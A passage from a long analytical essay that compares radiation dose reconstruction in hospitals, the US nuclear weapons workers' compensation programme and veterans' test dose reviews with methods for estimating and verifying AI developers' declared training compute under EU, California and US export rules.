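| Vascular | 148.2 µSv | 16.6 µSv | 9 |
| Neuroradiology | 656.0 µSv | 8.9 µSv | 74 |

Nurses in the cardiology rooms typically recorded about 1 µSv, so the fixed reading was roughly 600 times theirs. In all five rooms, an unadjusted reading from the C-arm would have greatly overstated workers' doses. The fixed dosimeter was unshielded and close to the patient, whereas doctors could stand behind a transparent lead screen hung from the ceiling. Ortiz López and colleagues estimate that such screens reduce the dose to the head and neck by a factor of 2 to 10, depending on how well staff position them.

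These ratios are a rough guide, because the medians for fixed and worn monitors come from somewhat different sets of procedures. The doctors' readings also include those of assistants and trainees, who may have received much lower doses than the doctor in charge.

The differences between rooms are a bigger problem for dose reconstruction than the size of the ratios. The vascular room had the lowest fixed reading, which Vano and colleagues attribute to its many very short procedures, but its doctors had the highest worn readings. An investigator who applied Cardiology 3's ratio of 55 to the vascular room would estimate a doctor's dose at 148.2 ÷ 55 = 2.7 µSv, about a sixth of the actual median. Doctors in that room probably had more trouble using the screen. Their worn readings exceeded 5% of the fixed reading in 49% to 79% of procedures, depending on the doctor, compared with 6% to 44% for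 the cardiologists.

A ratio from the correct room can also be wrong for an individual case. During one examination of the blood vessels in the brain, the C-arm dosimeter recorded 1,074 µSv and the main doctor's dosimeter recorded 185 µSv, or 17% of the fixed reading. The patient's dose was not unusual. Applying the neuroradiology room's ratio of 74 would have put the doctor's dose at about 15 µSv, less than a twelfth of the measured dose. The moment-by-moment readings showed the doctor was poorly protected at the beginning and end of the procedure. Anyone reconstructing the dose from the fixed dosimeter would need to know how the doctor used the screen, which is the sort of detail people forget.

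The Brazilian study deliberately made no correction for position. Alvarez and colleagues placed their dosimeters 0.6 m from the centre of the X-ray detector and treated the readings as the dose to a staff member who stayed at that distance without an apron. The average over 1,231 procedures was 5.8 µSv. They compared this with an average of 2.4 µSv measured at surgeons' eyes in an earlier study of orthopaedic operations. They had expected their own figure to be higher because a surgeon's eyes are farther from the patient than the dosimeters were. The types of operation also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of distance.

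Almén and colleagues tried to calculate the position correction in detail. They used a depth-sensing camera in a Swedish hospital to track where the doctor stood, and took the timing and settings of each X-ray exposure from the machine's log. A computer simulation followed the radiation from the tube through the patient to the doctor. During one seven-second sequence of images, the doctor stepped back from the patient while the machine was still running. The simulation gave 22 µSv if the doctor was assumed to stay at the starting position and 7 µSv if it included the movement. The doctor's dosimeters recorded an average of 5 µSv. The movement therefore changed the simulated dose by a factor of three, and no access log or work permit would have recorded it.

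The camera did not track the ceiling screen. The researchers entered its approximate position by hand for that sequence, but left it out of their simulations of a longer procedure with 186 exposures. Three versions of the simulation gave average doses of 20, 35 and 53 µSv, while the worn dosimeters averaged 18 µSv. Leaving out a shield should raise the estimate, so the omission may account for much of the excess. But the simulations also used different models of the patient and calculated the dose at different points on the doctor's body, so the comparison cannot show how much of the excess came from omitting the screen.

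## Deciding how pessimistic to be and when to stop

Investigators rarely have the time or the data to correct a reading as carefully as the Swedish researchers did. Often they don't need to, because many decisions depend only on whether a dose was above or below a certain level. The US compensation programme for nuclear weapons workers relies heavily on this. Its rules let staff stop work on a claim as soon as more precision could not change the result. *Program Update* (Marion-Moss, 2026) reports that the programme had completed 53,209 dose reconstructions by 30 July 2026.

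### Three reasons to stop

A claim qualifies if the probability of causation, the share of the worker's total cancer risk that is due to workplace radiation, is at least 50%. The dose needed to reach 50% varies with the type of cancer and the worker's personal details.

Section 82.10(k) of the Code of Federal Regulations allows NIOSH to stop its research when any one of these conditions holds:

- the dose found so far is evidently enough to qualify the claim;
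- the dose is too low to qualify even under worst-case assumptions;
- the research is complete.

A worst-case assumption assigns "the highest reasonably possible value" to a dose, based on reliable science, documented experience and relevant data. NIOSH can use such assumptions to stop its research early only if it is evident that more work would not produce a qualifying dose, and it must explain its reasoning to the claimant.

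Suppose a claim would qualify at 160 mSv. If the badge readings from the worker's first five years already add up to 200 mSv, NIOSH can stop, because the later years can only increase the total. It can also stop if worst-case assumptions for the whole career give 40 mSv. If the evidence is consistent with anything from 90 to 250 mSv, staff have to keep narrowing the range. The same reasoning would apply to a developer's training compute and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. An upper bound below the threshold would clear the developer, a lower bound above it would establish an excess, and the estimate would need to be more precise only if the threshold fell between the two bounds.

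A worst-case figure above the threshold does not settle a claim. Merwin, Smith and colleagues (2008) write in *External Dose Reconstruction Under Part B of the Energy Employees Compensation Act* that the analyst must then either refine the estimate and show that the probability is below 50%, or explain why the data do not allow any refinement. If the analyst does neither, the claim can succeed on a dose that is probably too high.

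NIOSH takes extra care over close cases. It calculates the probability of causation with a simulation that draws random values for the uncertain quantities, so the result varies slightly from run to run. NIOSH's *Probability of Causation (PC) News & Updates* reported in August 2024 that the simulation needs larger samples when the result is close to 50%. An error of half a percentage point could reverse the decision on a claim at 49.8%, but not on one at 10%.

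The partial dose used in the first stopping condition is not always a true lower bound. It leaves out some sources of radiation, but the analyst may have estimated the others generously. A successful claim therefore proves that the worker qualified under the programme's rules, but not that he or she received the assigned dose.

Like notional doses, the doses reported after an early stop are unsuitable for research. *Implications of Claimant-Favorable Approaches Used in Dose and Probability of Causation Calculations* (Merwin, Stewart and colleagues, 2008) reports that staff typically overestimate internal doses, those from radioactive material inside the body, in claims that fail and underestimate or ignore them in claims that succeed. Many reports list internal doses of tens of millisieverts for workers who certainly received much less.

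### Doses too small for the badge to register

A badge reading of zero does not mean that the worker received no dose. In the 1940s and 1950s, the badges at US weapons sites typically could not detect less than 0.30 to 0.40 mSv, as Merwin and colleagues report in their paper on external dose. By the 1980s the limit was 0.10 mSv or lower. The dose that a badge may have received but could not register is the missed dose, and NIOSH adds an estimate of it to the worker's total:

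maximum missed dose = detection limit × number of zero readings

median missed dose = maximum missed dose ÷ 2

NIOSH treats the missed dose as a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the dose follows a bell curve. The geometric standard deviation is 1.52, so about two-thirds of the distribution lies between the median divided by 1.52 and the median multiplied by 1.52. The 95th percentile is 1.52^1.645, or about 2, times the median, which matches the maximum in the first formula. Since a lognormal distribution has no upper limit, this leaves a 5% chance of a missed dose larger than the badges could have missed.

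If a worker wore a new badge every week for a year, each with a detection limit of 0.30 mSv, and every reading was zero, the maximum missed dose is 52 × 0.30 = 15.6 mSv and the median is 7.8 mSv. Even the median is above the 6 mSv a year at which a British employer must now classify a worker.

The 7.8 mSv figure also appears in the co-worker data that NIOSH uses for people who had no badges. Merwin and colleagues tabulate median annual doses at six sites. The median was exactly 7.8 mSv every year from 1947 to 1958 at K-25, a uranium enrichment plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and every year from 1945 to 1952 at X-10, a nearby laboratory.

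The table includes missed doses, but the link between the repeated figure and 52 weekly badges is an inference from the arithmetic, which the paper does not make. If it is right, the typical monitored worker at these sites had a full year of zero readings, and the median reflects how sensitive the badges were and how often the sites changed them, with almost no information about the radiation there.

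A later change at K-25 fits this explanation. The median fell from 8.35 mSv in 1974 to 0.62 mSv in 1975 and 0.60 mSv in 1976. A thirteenfold drop in radiation within a year seems less likely than a change in the badges or their schedule. Four badges a year with a detection limit of 0.30 mSv would give 0.60 mSv, and so would twelve with a limit of 0.10 mSv.

The method is reasonable for people who regularly received doses near the detection limit. But as Merwin and colleagues point out in their paper on pessimistic assumptions, such a person would very probably have had at least one positive reading. A long run of zeros is therefore evidence that the weekly dose was well below the limit, yet NIOSH's formula increases the assigned dose with each additional zero.

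The formula can also treat similar workers very differently. For a K-25 employee with no badge and no known contact with radiation, the programme would typically assign a dose for the general radiation around the site, which it puts at no more than 1.3 mSv a year. It could assign six times as much to a colleague who did the same job but happened to wear a badge.

### How pessimistic assumptions multiply

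One example in the paper on external dose covers one year, 1958, in the career of a hypothetical reactor worker at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. His badges recorded 2.4 mSv that year. He changed them every two weeks, and 23 of the 26 readings were zero. He later developed prostate cancer. The analyst expects the claim to fail and makes a deliberately high estimate.

| Component | Assigned dose |
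|---|---|
| Recorded dose, increased for possible badge and laboratory errors | 3.36 mSv |
| Missed dose for 23 zero readings | 4.60 mSv |
| Neutron dose inferred from the recorded dose | 5.44 mSv |
| Neutron dose inferred from the missed dose | 7.45 mSv |
| General radiation around the site and one medical X-ray at work | 1.68 mSv |
| Total | 22.53 mSv |

The assigned dose is more than nine times the recorded one. Badges of the period measured neutrons poorly, so the analyst estimates the neutron dose by multiplying the dose from gamma rays and X-rays by a ratio. The median ratio for these reactors was 0.18, but the example uses the 95th percentile, 0.82. The largest item in the table comes from applying this higher ratio to a dose that no badge recorded. With the median ratio, the total would be about 12.5 mSv.

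The calculation works well for deciding when to stop. Under the programme's rules, a prostate cancer claim might need a total dose of roughly 230 to 450 mSv to succeed, depending on how uncertain the dose is. If this was the man's only year of exposure, even the inflated figure is far too low, and the analyst can stop. Ten such years would add up to about 225 mSv, which is so close to that range that the analyst would probably have to replace some of the pessimistic values with better ones. The comparison is approximate because the range assumes exposure to X-rays and gamma rays, without neutrons.

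For workers without badges, how pessimistic the estimate is depends on a judgement about their jobs. NIOSH assigns the median co-worker dose to workers exposed only intermittently and the 95th percentile to those exposed routinely. At the Hanford plutonium site in Washington state, these doses were 3.1 and 27.6 mSv for 1960, so the analyst's judgement could change the result ninefold. Merwin and colleagues consider both figures high for most of the workers assigned them, partly because sites tended to give badges to the most exposed workers.

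Combining several pessimistic values produces a result far more pessimistic than any one of them. Suppose a dose is the product of three independent quantities, each lognormally distributed with a geometric standard deviation of 2. The 95th percentile of each is about 3.1 (2^1.645) times its median. If an analyst uses the 95th percentile for all three, the result is about 31 times the median dose.

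The 95th percentile of the dose itself is only 2^(1.645 × √3), or about 7.2, times the median, because the three quantities are unlikely to all be high at once. The analyst's figure is more than four times as large. The true dose has about a 1 in 450 chance of exceeding that figure, compared with a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the actual 95th percentile. The gap between the two figures is smaller if the quantities tend to rise and fall together.

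Sometimes a single unknown matters more than all of this. In their paper on pessimistic assumptions, Merwin and colleagues describe a hypothetical uranium worker with lymphoma whose urine samples never showed any uranium. The missed dose depends on how easily the uranium dissolved. Less soluble uranium stays in the chest longer and reaches the urine more slowly, so the worker could have inhaled much more of it without any showing up in the samples.

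| Assumed solubility | Dose to lymph nodes in the chest | Calculated probability of causation (99th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.19 mSv | 0.04% |
| Medium | 5.11 mSv | 1.61% |
| Low | 15,700 mSv | 97.07% |

If nobody knows which form of uranium the worker handled, NIOSH assumes the least soluble one, and the claim succeeds. The assigned dose is more than 80,000 times the dose for the most soluble form.

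The last pessimistic step is in the compensation test. The simulation produces a range of possible probabilities of causation, and a claim qualifies if the 99th percentile of that range is at least 50%. US courts have often asked instead whether the best estimate exceeds 50%. The next table shows how using the 99th percentile affects the result for several cancers. The figures are for a man born in 1936, exposed evenly from 1970 to 1979 and diagnosed in 2000. The lung cancer row assumes that he never smoked.

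| Cancer | Dose needed if known exactly | Median probability at that dose | Dose needed if uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 83 mSv | 10.7% | 37 mSv |
| Leukaemia (most types) | 114 mSv | 21.9% | 38 mSv |
| Lung | 160 mSv | 11.8% | 75 mSv |
| Stomach | 209 mSv | 6.0% | 104 mSv |

A stomach cancer can therefore qualify when the median estimate of the chance that radiation caused it is 6%. The last column gives the median of a dose distribution with a geometric standard deviation of 3. A wide distribution includes some very high doses, which strongly influence the 99th percentile, so a worker whose dose is poorly known can qualify with a median estimate less than half the dose a well-documented worker would need.

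A worker with more than one cancer has a further advantage. If two cancers have probabilities of 30% and 40%, the chance that radiation caused at least one of them is 1 − (0.7 × 0.6) = 58%, and the claim qualifies. The programme treats the cancers as independent, even for claimants with dozens of skin cancers, because it has no criterion for deciding which ones are related.

### How many claims succeed

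By 19 September 2007, the Department of Labor had decided 12,391 cases and approved 31.7% of them. Merwin and colleagues compare this with a prediction that radiation causes at most "a percent or two" of cancers in US nuclear weapons workers. Among claimants with a single cancer, the approval rate was 70.1% for lung cancer and 2.7% for cancers of the male genital organs, which include prostate cancer.

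Four of the paper's five authors worked for a consultancy that NIOSH funded to work on the paper, and the fifth worked for NIOSH itself. They were also responding to criticism that the programme denied too many claims. The comparison has a weakness too, because people with higher doses may be more likely to apply. But that effect would have to be very strong to explain a gap of more than tenfold, and anyone can check the pessimistic steps in the programme's published methods.

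Their claim that there is "essentially no chance" that radiation caused the cancer in a rejected case is harder to accept, because a low probability of causation is not zero. If the true probability averaged 1% among rejected claims, radiation would have caused about 400 of the 39,557 cancers for which NIOSH's dose reconstructions had led to a probability below 50% by July 2026. A test with a 50% threshold cannot identify those workers, however generous the dose estimates are.

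The success rate has since fallen slightly. Marion-Moss reports that 13,652, or 26%, of all the reconstructions completed by July 2026 reached the 50% threshold. Hanauer (2026) reports in *Department of Labor’s Presentation to the National Institute for Occupational Safety* that the government had paid about $33.0 billion by 7 August, half in compensation and half in medical bills. The total also covers illnesses caused by other workplace hazards, such as beryllium, so it is not the cost of the dose reconstruction rules alone.

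### Supposed upper bounds that were too low

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's programme for veterans of nuclear weapons tests had a similar aim but often missed it. Its policy was to report an upper bound with no more than a 5% chance of being below the true dose. In a 2003 review, the National Research Council checked 99 randomly selected reconstructions against this standard.

The reviewers judged that many of the programme's upper bounds were too low. For gamma radiation from outside the body, they thought a credible upper bound would often be two to three times the central estimate, but the programme's bounds were often only 10% to 20% above it. The bounds for neutrons were always too low, by a factor of about three to five, though few veterans had received significant neutron doses. These factors are expert judgements, because the reviewers had no true doses for comparison.

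The problem was worst when analysts had no badge readings and worked from radiation surveys and assumptions about where a man had been. A margin of 10% or 20% might cover instrument error but not the possibility that he had been somewhere else. The National Research Council found that the account of the veteran's exposure appeared incorrect, incomplete or suspect in at least 20 of the 99 cases.

Analysts tended to assume that everyone had followed the safety rules, and they rarely asked the veterans whether they had. They assumed, for instance, that crews cleaning contaminated ships had left on time and that a man who returned a badge had worn it.

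One veteran had belonged to a platoon that monitored radiation at the Nevada tests, and most of his badge records were missing. The analyst calculated a most probable dose of 31.2 mSv and then, to give him the benefit of the doubt, assigned him 60 mSv, the operational limit. Seven members of the platoon had exceeded that limit and been barred from further radiation work. There was no sign that this man had been barred, so the analyst argued that he must have stayed below the limit.

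The veteran, however, remembered driving alone near the site of an explosion, getting lost and ending up inside an area that monitors were not supposed to enter. The analyst doubted the story, noted that the resulting dose could not be estimated without more information, and left it out of the calculation, in effect counting it as zero. The reviewers agreed that the man's true external dose could have been much higher than 60 mSv. Like Britain's notional dose, the 60 mSv figure came from a limit and was not a true upper bound.

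The programme's estimates of doses from inhaled material were flawed in a different way, because analysts ignored fallout from earlier tests that a new blast threw back into the air. As a result, the estimates were far too low for some troops who were close to an explosion or entered the area soon afterwards. Many other estimates were probably high enough, because analysts had deliberately overestimated the amount of radioactive dust in the air. But pessimistic values for every quantity in a calculation do not protect against a source of radiation that the calculation leaves out.

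Outsiders would have found such mistakes hard to spot. The programme's written procedures did not discuss how to estimate upper bounds. The reviewers considered the documentation unsatisfactory in a large majority of the 99 cases, and some of the calculations were illegible.

The errors probably changed the outcome for only a small number of veterans. Most had received doses so low that even a credible upper bound would not have qualified them for compensation. Apart from skin cancer claims, fewer than 1% of claims that depended on a dose estimate had succeeded. But the National Research Council concluded that more credible upper bounds would have led to compensation for some veterans, such as non-smokers with lung cancer who had inhaled much more radioactive dust than their files showed.

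### When no adequate estimate is possible

Some records are too poor even for a worst-case estimate. If NIOSH cannot complete a reconstruction for a weapons worker, section 82.12 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires it to tell the claimant which information was missing. The Department of Labor then recommends denying the claim, because it cannot calculate a probability without a dose.

*The Energy Employees Occupational Illness*, a Congressional Research Service report, describes two routes to compensation for a claimant with cancer: dose reconstruction and the Special Exposure Cohort. The cohort consists of classes of workers, typically people who worked at a particular site during a particular period. Members who develop one of the listed cancers can receive compensation without a dose estimate. The list includes lung cancer, thyroid cancer and most types of leukaemia, but not prostate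 or skin cancer, so a member with either of those still needs a dose reconstruction.

The cohort avoids the need to invent an extremely high dose for people whose records are missing. A member of a recognised class who has a listed cancer can qualify without a dose estimate, whereas an individual claim would fail without one.

The government had added 132 classes to the Special Exposure Cohort by April 2026 (Hughes, 2026, *Special Exposure Cohort Overview*). By July, 3,739 cases had left dose reconstruction because of the cohort. Their removal may partly explain why the success rate among reconstructions has fallen since 2007, because lung cancer claims had the highest success rate and lung cancer is on the cohort's list.

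Experts can disagree about whether a dose reconstruction is possible. The Advisory Board on Radiation and Worker Health's *Summary Proceedings* (2026) record a dispute over subcontracted construction workers at the Savannah River Site. The site tested these workers for internal contamination after particular jobs, and some of the results from the early 1990s are missing. The contractor that ran the site introduced a formal procedure for these tests in 1992, but a working group of the board concluded that the contractor had taken some time to implement it fully. The group recommended adding the workers employed from 1991 to 1993 to the cohort.

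NIOSH argued that it could reconstruct the doses. It had very many test results from the site, and the results for monitored subcontractors did not differ from those for other monitored workers. Average doses were well below 1 mSv. This is good evidence about the typical worker, but it does not provide an upper bound on the dose of an untested worker who did an unusual job. *Special Exposure Cohort Overview* (Nelson, 2026) reports that the board voted 9 to 3 to add the class and that the government had done so by August.

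A similar dispute over Los Alamos National Laboratory was still open in August. NIOSH maintained that it could use work permits and other evidence to set an upper bound on doses in one area of the laboratory from 1996 to 2005.

NIOSH and the board's technical contractor agree that no universal method exists for judging whether a set of co-worker data is complete enough, because every site is different (Barton, 2026, *Status and Update of Special Exposure Cohort (SEC) Issue Discussion*). But NIOSH thinks the data should cover a majority of the most highly exposed workers. To check this, investigators need to know who those workers were, even if their readings are missing.

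## What developers declare and which fixed records exist

An AI developer's declaration of training compute is the counterpart of a radiation badge reading. Unlike the badge reading, which is a measurement, the declaration comes from a calculation, because developers don't normally count the operations in a training run one by one. Erben and colleagues stress that the parameter-based and hardware-based methods both give only approximations.

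### Two formulas for the declared figure

The parameter-based formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of a word. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. The training software then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about 4 more FLOP per parameter. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and only those active parameters count towards the compute. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, needs a twentieth of the compute it would need if all of them were active.

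Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. It leaves out the computation that relates the tokens in a text to one another, which grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues include this computation in a more detailed count and get 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of about 6%. The difference is small because only about 5% of the training used very long texts.

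The hardware-based formula is:

training compute = chips × peak rate × duration × utilisation

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for AI developers give the example of an image generator trained for 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak rate of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is 200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5, or about 10^23 FLOP. If the number of chips changed during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

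Utilisation is often the most uncertain of the four terms. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20% to 60% for language models. *Estimation*, which explains how the research group Epoch AI compiles its database of AI models, gives 30% to 50% for large training runs. The peak rate can also be ambiguous, because many chips perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The developers of a medical model called MedBERT reported using one chip for a week, but did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised circuits for AI arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that this missing information alone could change the result by a factor of four.

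The two formulas usually agree within a factor of two, according to Erben and colleagues. For 23 models whose developers had published enough information to use both, the typical difference was a factor of 1.4. Those developers were unusually open, so the formulas may agree less closely for other developers' models.

A factor of two does not change whether the largest models exceed the EU threshold. EconoTimes reported in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) that Sacks, a former Trump administration adviser, put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP. Half of that is still 50 times the threshold. But if a developer's two estimates are 0.8 and 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the choice of formula determines whether the model appears to exceed it.

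Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design, since an outsider using the hardware formula often has to guess the utilisation. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware formula for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and does not reveal the model's design. These preferences are compatible because a developer can measure its own utilisation. An investigator with only fixed records has to use the hardware formula and may have to guess the utilisation.

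Under Epoch AI's confidence ratings, the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the estimate, with 90% confidence, if the developer has reported every term or the only assumption is a typical utilisation. If an investigator also has to assume the hardware and the training time, the factor is typically 31. The 90% range for an estimate of 10^25 FLOP would then run from 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26, which includes both the EU and the California thresholds.

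### What the law asks developers to declare

Article 53 and Annex XI of the EU AI Act require providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes the compute used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. Providers must give it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate certain outputs, such as text. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the models pose systemic risk.

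Under Article 52, a provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will, and include the information needed to demonstrate this. A developer whose model stays just below the threshold may therefore have a compute figure on file that no regulator has seen.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines let developers use any method, as long as they judge the result to be accurate within 30% of the reported figure. Developers must document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. If a developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true value could be almost 1.2 × 10^25. The reported figure must be below about 7.7 × 10^24 for the whole margin to fall under the 10^25 threshold. If a developer's two estimates differed by a factor of two, at least one would be outside the permitted margin.

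Erben and colleagues recommend using both formulas and taking the harmonic mean, which is never higher than the ordinary average. For estimates of 0.8 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^25, the harmonic mean is about 1.07 × 10^25 and the average is 1.2 × 10^25. This biases the result slightly low, whereas the pessimistic rules for radiation doses bias it high. The Commission's annex on training compute contains no equivalent of Britain's notional dose.

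A regulator could also compare the two estimates to check a declaration. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a difference of more than a factor of 10 as evidence of non-compliance. This test is much looser than the 30% margin, and a developer that understated both by the same factor would pass it. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a developer's own figures cannot detect fraud.

The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can request information, evaluate a model, order its recall and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, so some may have to reconstruct compute figures for training runs that ended years earlier.

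The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties to evaluate models and reduce risks. As of early December, there appears to be no published case of a regulator demanding the logs behind a compute figure.

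California's SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and later modifications, such as fine-tuning, towards its threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, but not to file a compute figure. It sets no permitted margin of error, and developers must work out for themselves whether the law applies. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

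### Records tied to a site or cluster

Six kinds of fixed record could help replace or check a declaration. The table's last column describes common practice, which varies between companies, except where the table mentions a legal rule.

| Record | What it measures | Who holds it | Detail on time and user | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases and inventories | Number and type of chips | Owner, sellers, sometimes export authorities | Dates of delivery or stocktaking; shows the owner, not the user | Five years for US export records; otherwise the owner decides |
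| Scheduler and allocation logs | Which chips a job or customer had, and when | Whoever runs the cluster | Often to the second, by account or job | The operator decides; often months or years |
| Cloud bills | Chip-hours charged | Cloud company and customer | Usually hours or less, by account | Usually years, for tax and accounting |
| Chip telemetry | Activity, power draw and temperature of each chip | Whoever runs the cluster | Seconds to minutes; needs an allocation log to identify the user | Often days or weeks in full detail |
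| Network traffic | Data moving between chips, servers and sites | Cluster or network operator | Seconds to minutes; by machine | Often days or weeks in full detail |
| Building power | Electricity used by the whole site | Site operator and electricity supplier | Minutes to a month; no user | Years for bills; the operator decides for detailed readings |

No single record supplies every term in the hardware formula. An inventory gives the number of chips and their type, which determines the peak rate. Allocation logs and bills show how long the chips were used and by whom, while telemetry can help estimate utilisation. Traffic and power readings can show that a cluster was busy, but they don't give a FLOP count by themselves.

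When a developer rents its chips, it and the cloud company each have a copy of the bill, so the evidence survives if one copy is lost. A developer that owns its data centre may control every record except those of chip sales and electricity supply. A regulator who doubts the developer's declaration would then have to rely on those records, which give the least information about individual training runs.

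Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that US export filings show cumulative chip shipments, which may differ from the number of chips now at a site. The general US record-keeping rules for exporters do not cover inventory logs, but data centres with a special pre-approval must keep them and report twice a year.

Inspectors can check serial numbers, but these can be forged. In a 2026 case involving people affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, US prosecutors alleged that smugglers had set up non-working replicas with copied labels and serial-number stickers in place of servers they had already shipped to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the equipment works and looking for signs of tampering.

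An honest inventory should go out of date slowly unless the owner buys, sells or moves chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults.

Monitoring software often defines utilisation differently from the hardware formula, so telemetry may not supply the missing figure. A common measure is the share of time a chip was doing any work at all. A chip can score 100% on that measure while achieving only 40% of its peak rate, so using the score in the hardware formula would overstate the compute by a factor of 2.5. Erben and colleagues add that when several programs share a chip, current tools cannot measure each program's utilisation.

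The most detailed records also tend to be deleted first. Prometheus, a widely used monitoring program, keeps its data for 15 days unless the operator changes the setting. The EU representative of a developer based outside the EU must keep a model's technical documentation for 10 years after its release. If someone later doubts the compute figure in that documentation, the telemetry that could have confirmed it may already have been deleted.

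Asking developers to submit all their logs would be impractical. Erben and colleagues report that in a cluster of 100,000 chips, some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes, which makes individual chip logs unwieldy. They suggest that regulators consider accepting the average number of chips in use, the average utilisation and the total running time instead. Regulators could still require developers to keep the underlying logs for a fixed period as evidence in case of a dispute.

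### An order of evidence for a missing declaration

The US compensation programme for nuclear weapons workers has a set order of evidence for missing doses. The AI Act and the Commission's compute annex have none for a missing declaration. The following order is an original proposal, adapted from the one in the US programme:

1. Surviving records of the training run, including backups, saved versions of the model and any forecast the developer sent to a regulator.
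2. Allocation logs for the dates of the run, with chip telemetry if it survives.
3. Cloud bills, with an assumed utilisation.
4. Chip inventories, with assumptions about how long the chips ran and how hard they worked.
5. Network traffic and building power, mainly as a check on the other records.
6. The known training compute of similar models.

A developer that loses its training logs normally still has the finished model and can count its parameters. If it can also establish from its data records how many tokens the model processed, it can recalculate the parameter-based compute figure. A radiation worker who loses a badge seldom has anything comparable from which to recalculate the dose.

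Data from similar models correspond to co-worker data in dose reconstruction, which investigators often prefer to area monitoring when a badge is missing. They come last here because similar models have much less in common with the model in question than two workers in the same room have with each other. Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from a model's scores on standard tests, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. But a developer with better data or methods can get the same score with less compute. Erben and colleagues think a regulator could use this approach to spot-check models that appear to be far below the threshold.

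A regulator that doubts a developer's declaration should give priority to records held by someone else. A cloud company's bill is better evidence than the developer's own allocation log, although the log is more detailed. Erben and colleagues warn that this advantage shrinks when the cloud company and the developer have close ties or belong to the same corporate group. If a developer splits its work among several cloud companies, no single bill shows the total.

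Jurisdiction is another obstacle. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so an EU regulator would often need another government's cooperation to obtain a cloud company's records. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary alternative, in which developers ask their cloud companies for the data and submit it as proof of compliance.

The order also depends on the question. It suits a best estimate, for which the most specific evidence is usually the most useful. But if the regulator only needs to know whether a small developer could have reached 10^25 FLOP, the inventory may be enough.

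### Compute provisioning audits

The closest existing proposal for putting these records to use comes from export control. Avellar and Grunewald suggest "compute provisioning audits", which would total up the FLOP that each customer received from a cloud company. They have in mind a possible US rule that would let foreign cloud companies buy American chips only if they limited how much compute they supplied to certain customers. The audit has four steps:

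1. The cloud company gathers allocation logs and billing or usage records for each customer, along with utilisation or power readings if it has them.
2. It calculates each customer's compute with the hardware formula. If it cannot measure utilisation, it uses a default value or infers the compute from power consumption.
3. It adds up each customer's jobs and checks the result against the chip-hours it billed.
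4. It reports the totals twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that enforces US export controls, or to accredited auditors.

The default utilisation could determine whether an estimate exceeds the EU threshold. Suppose a cloud company billed a customer for 10 million chip-hours on chips with a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP per second. At 20% utilisation the total is 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and at 60% it is 2.16 × 10^25. Both utilisation rates are within the normal range for training, but the first total is below the threshold and the second is more than double it.

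The third step would catch some mistakes, such as a job missing from the logs, but it would miss a wrong default utilisation, because the billed hours would still match. The cloud company performs all four steps, so the audit is only as trustworthy as the company's records unless an outsider examines them. Avellar and Grunewald accept that most of their proposals rely to some degree on documents that the companies could falsify.

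They rate the method's effectiveness as medium and describe it as relatively invasive. To limit the burden, they suggest applying it only to customers in high-risk countries who use more than a set number of chip-hours in a quarter. A customer could then spread its work among several cloud companies. The companies would probably have to share information to detect this, as banks do to detect fraud.

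The resulting figure would cover everything the customer did, including running finished models for users. That would suit a limit on the compute supplied to a customer, but the EU and California thresholds apply to individual models. A regulator using the audit to check the compute declared for a model would have to divide the total among the customer's projects.

### The US rule on data centres serving Chinese companies

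When Avellar and Grunewald wrote, US export rules did not directly regulate access to chips through the cloud. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed that with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule's stated purpose is to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

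According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone exporting or transferring the covered chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" compute to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres already supplying that much compute to these companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue.

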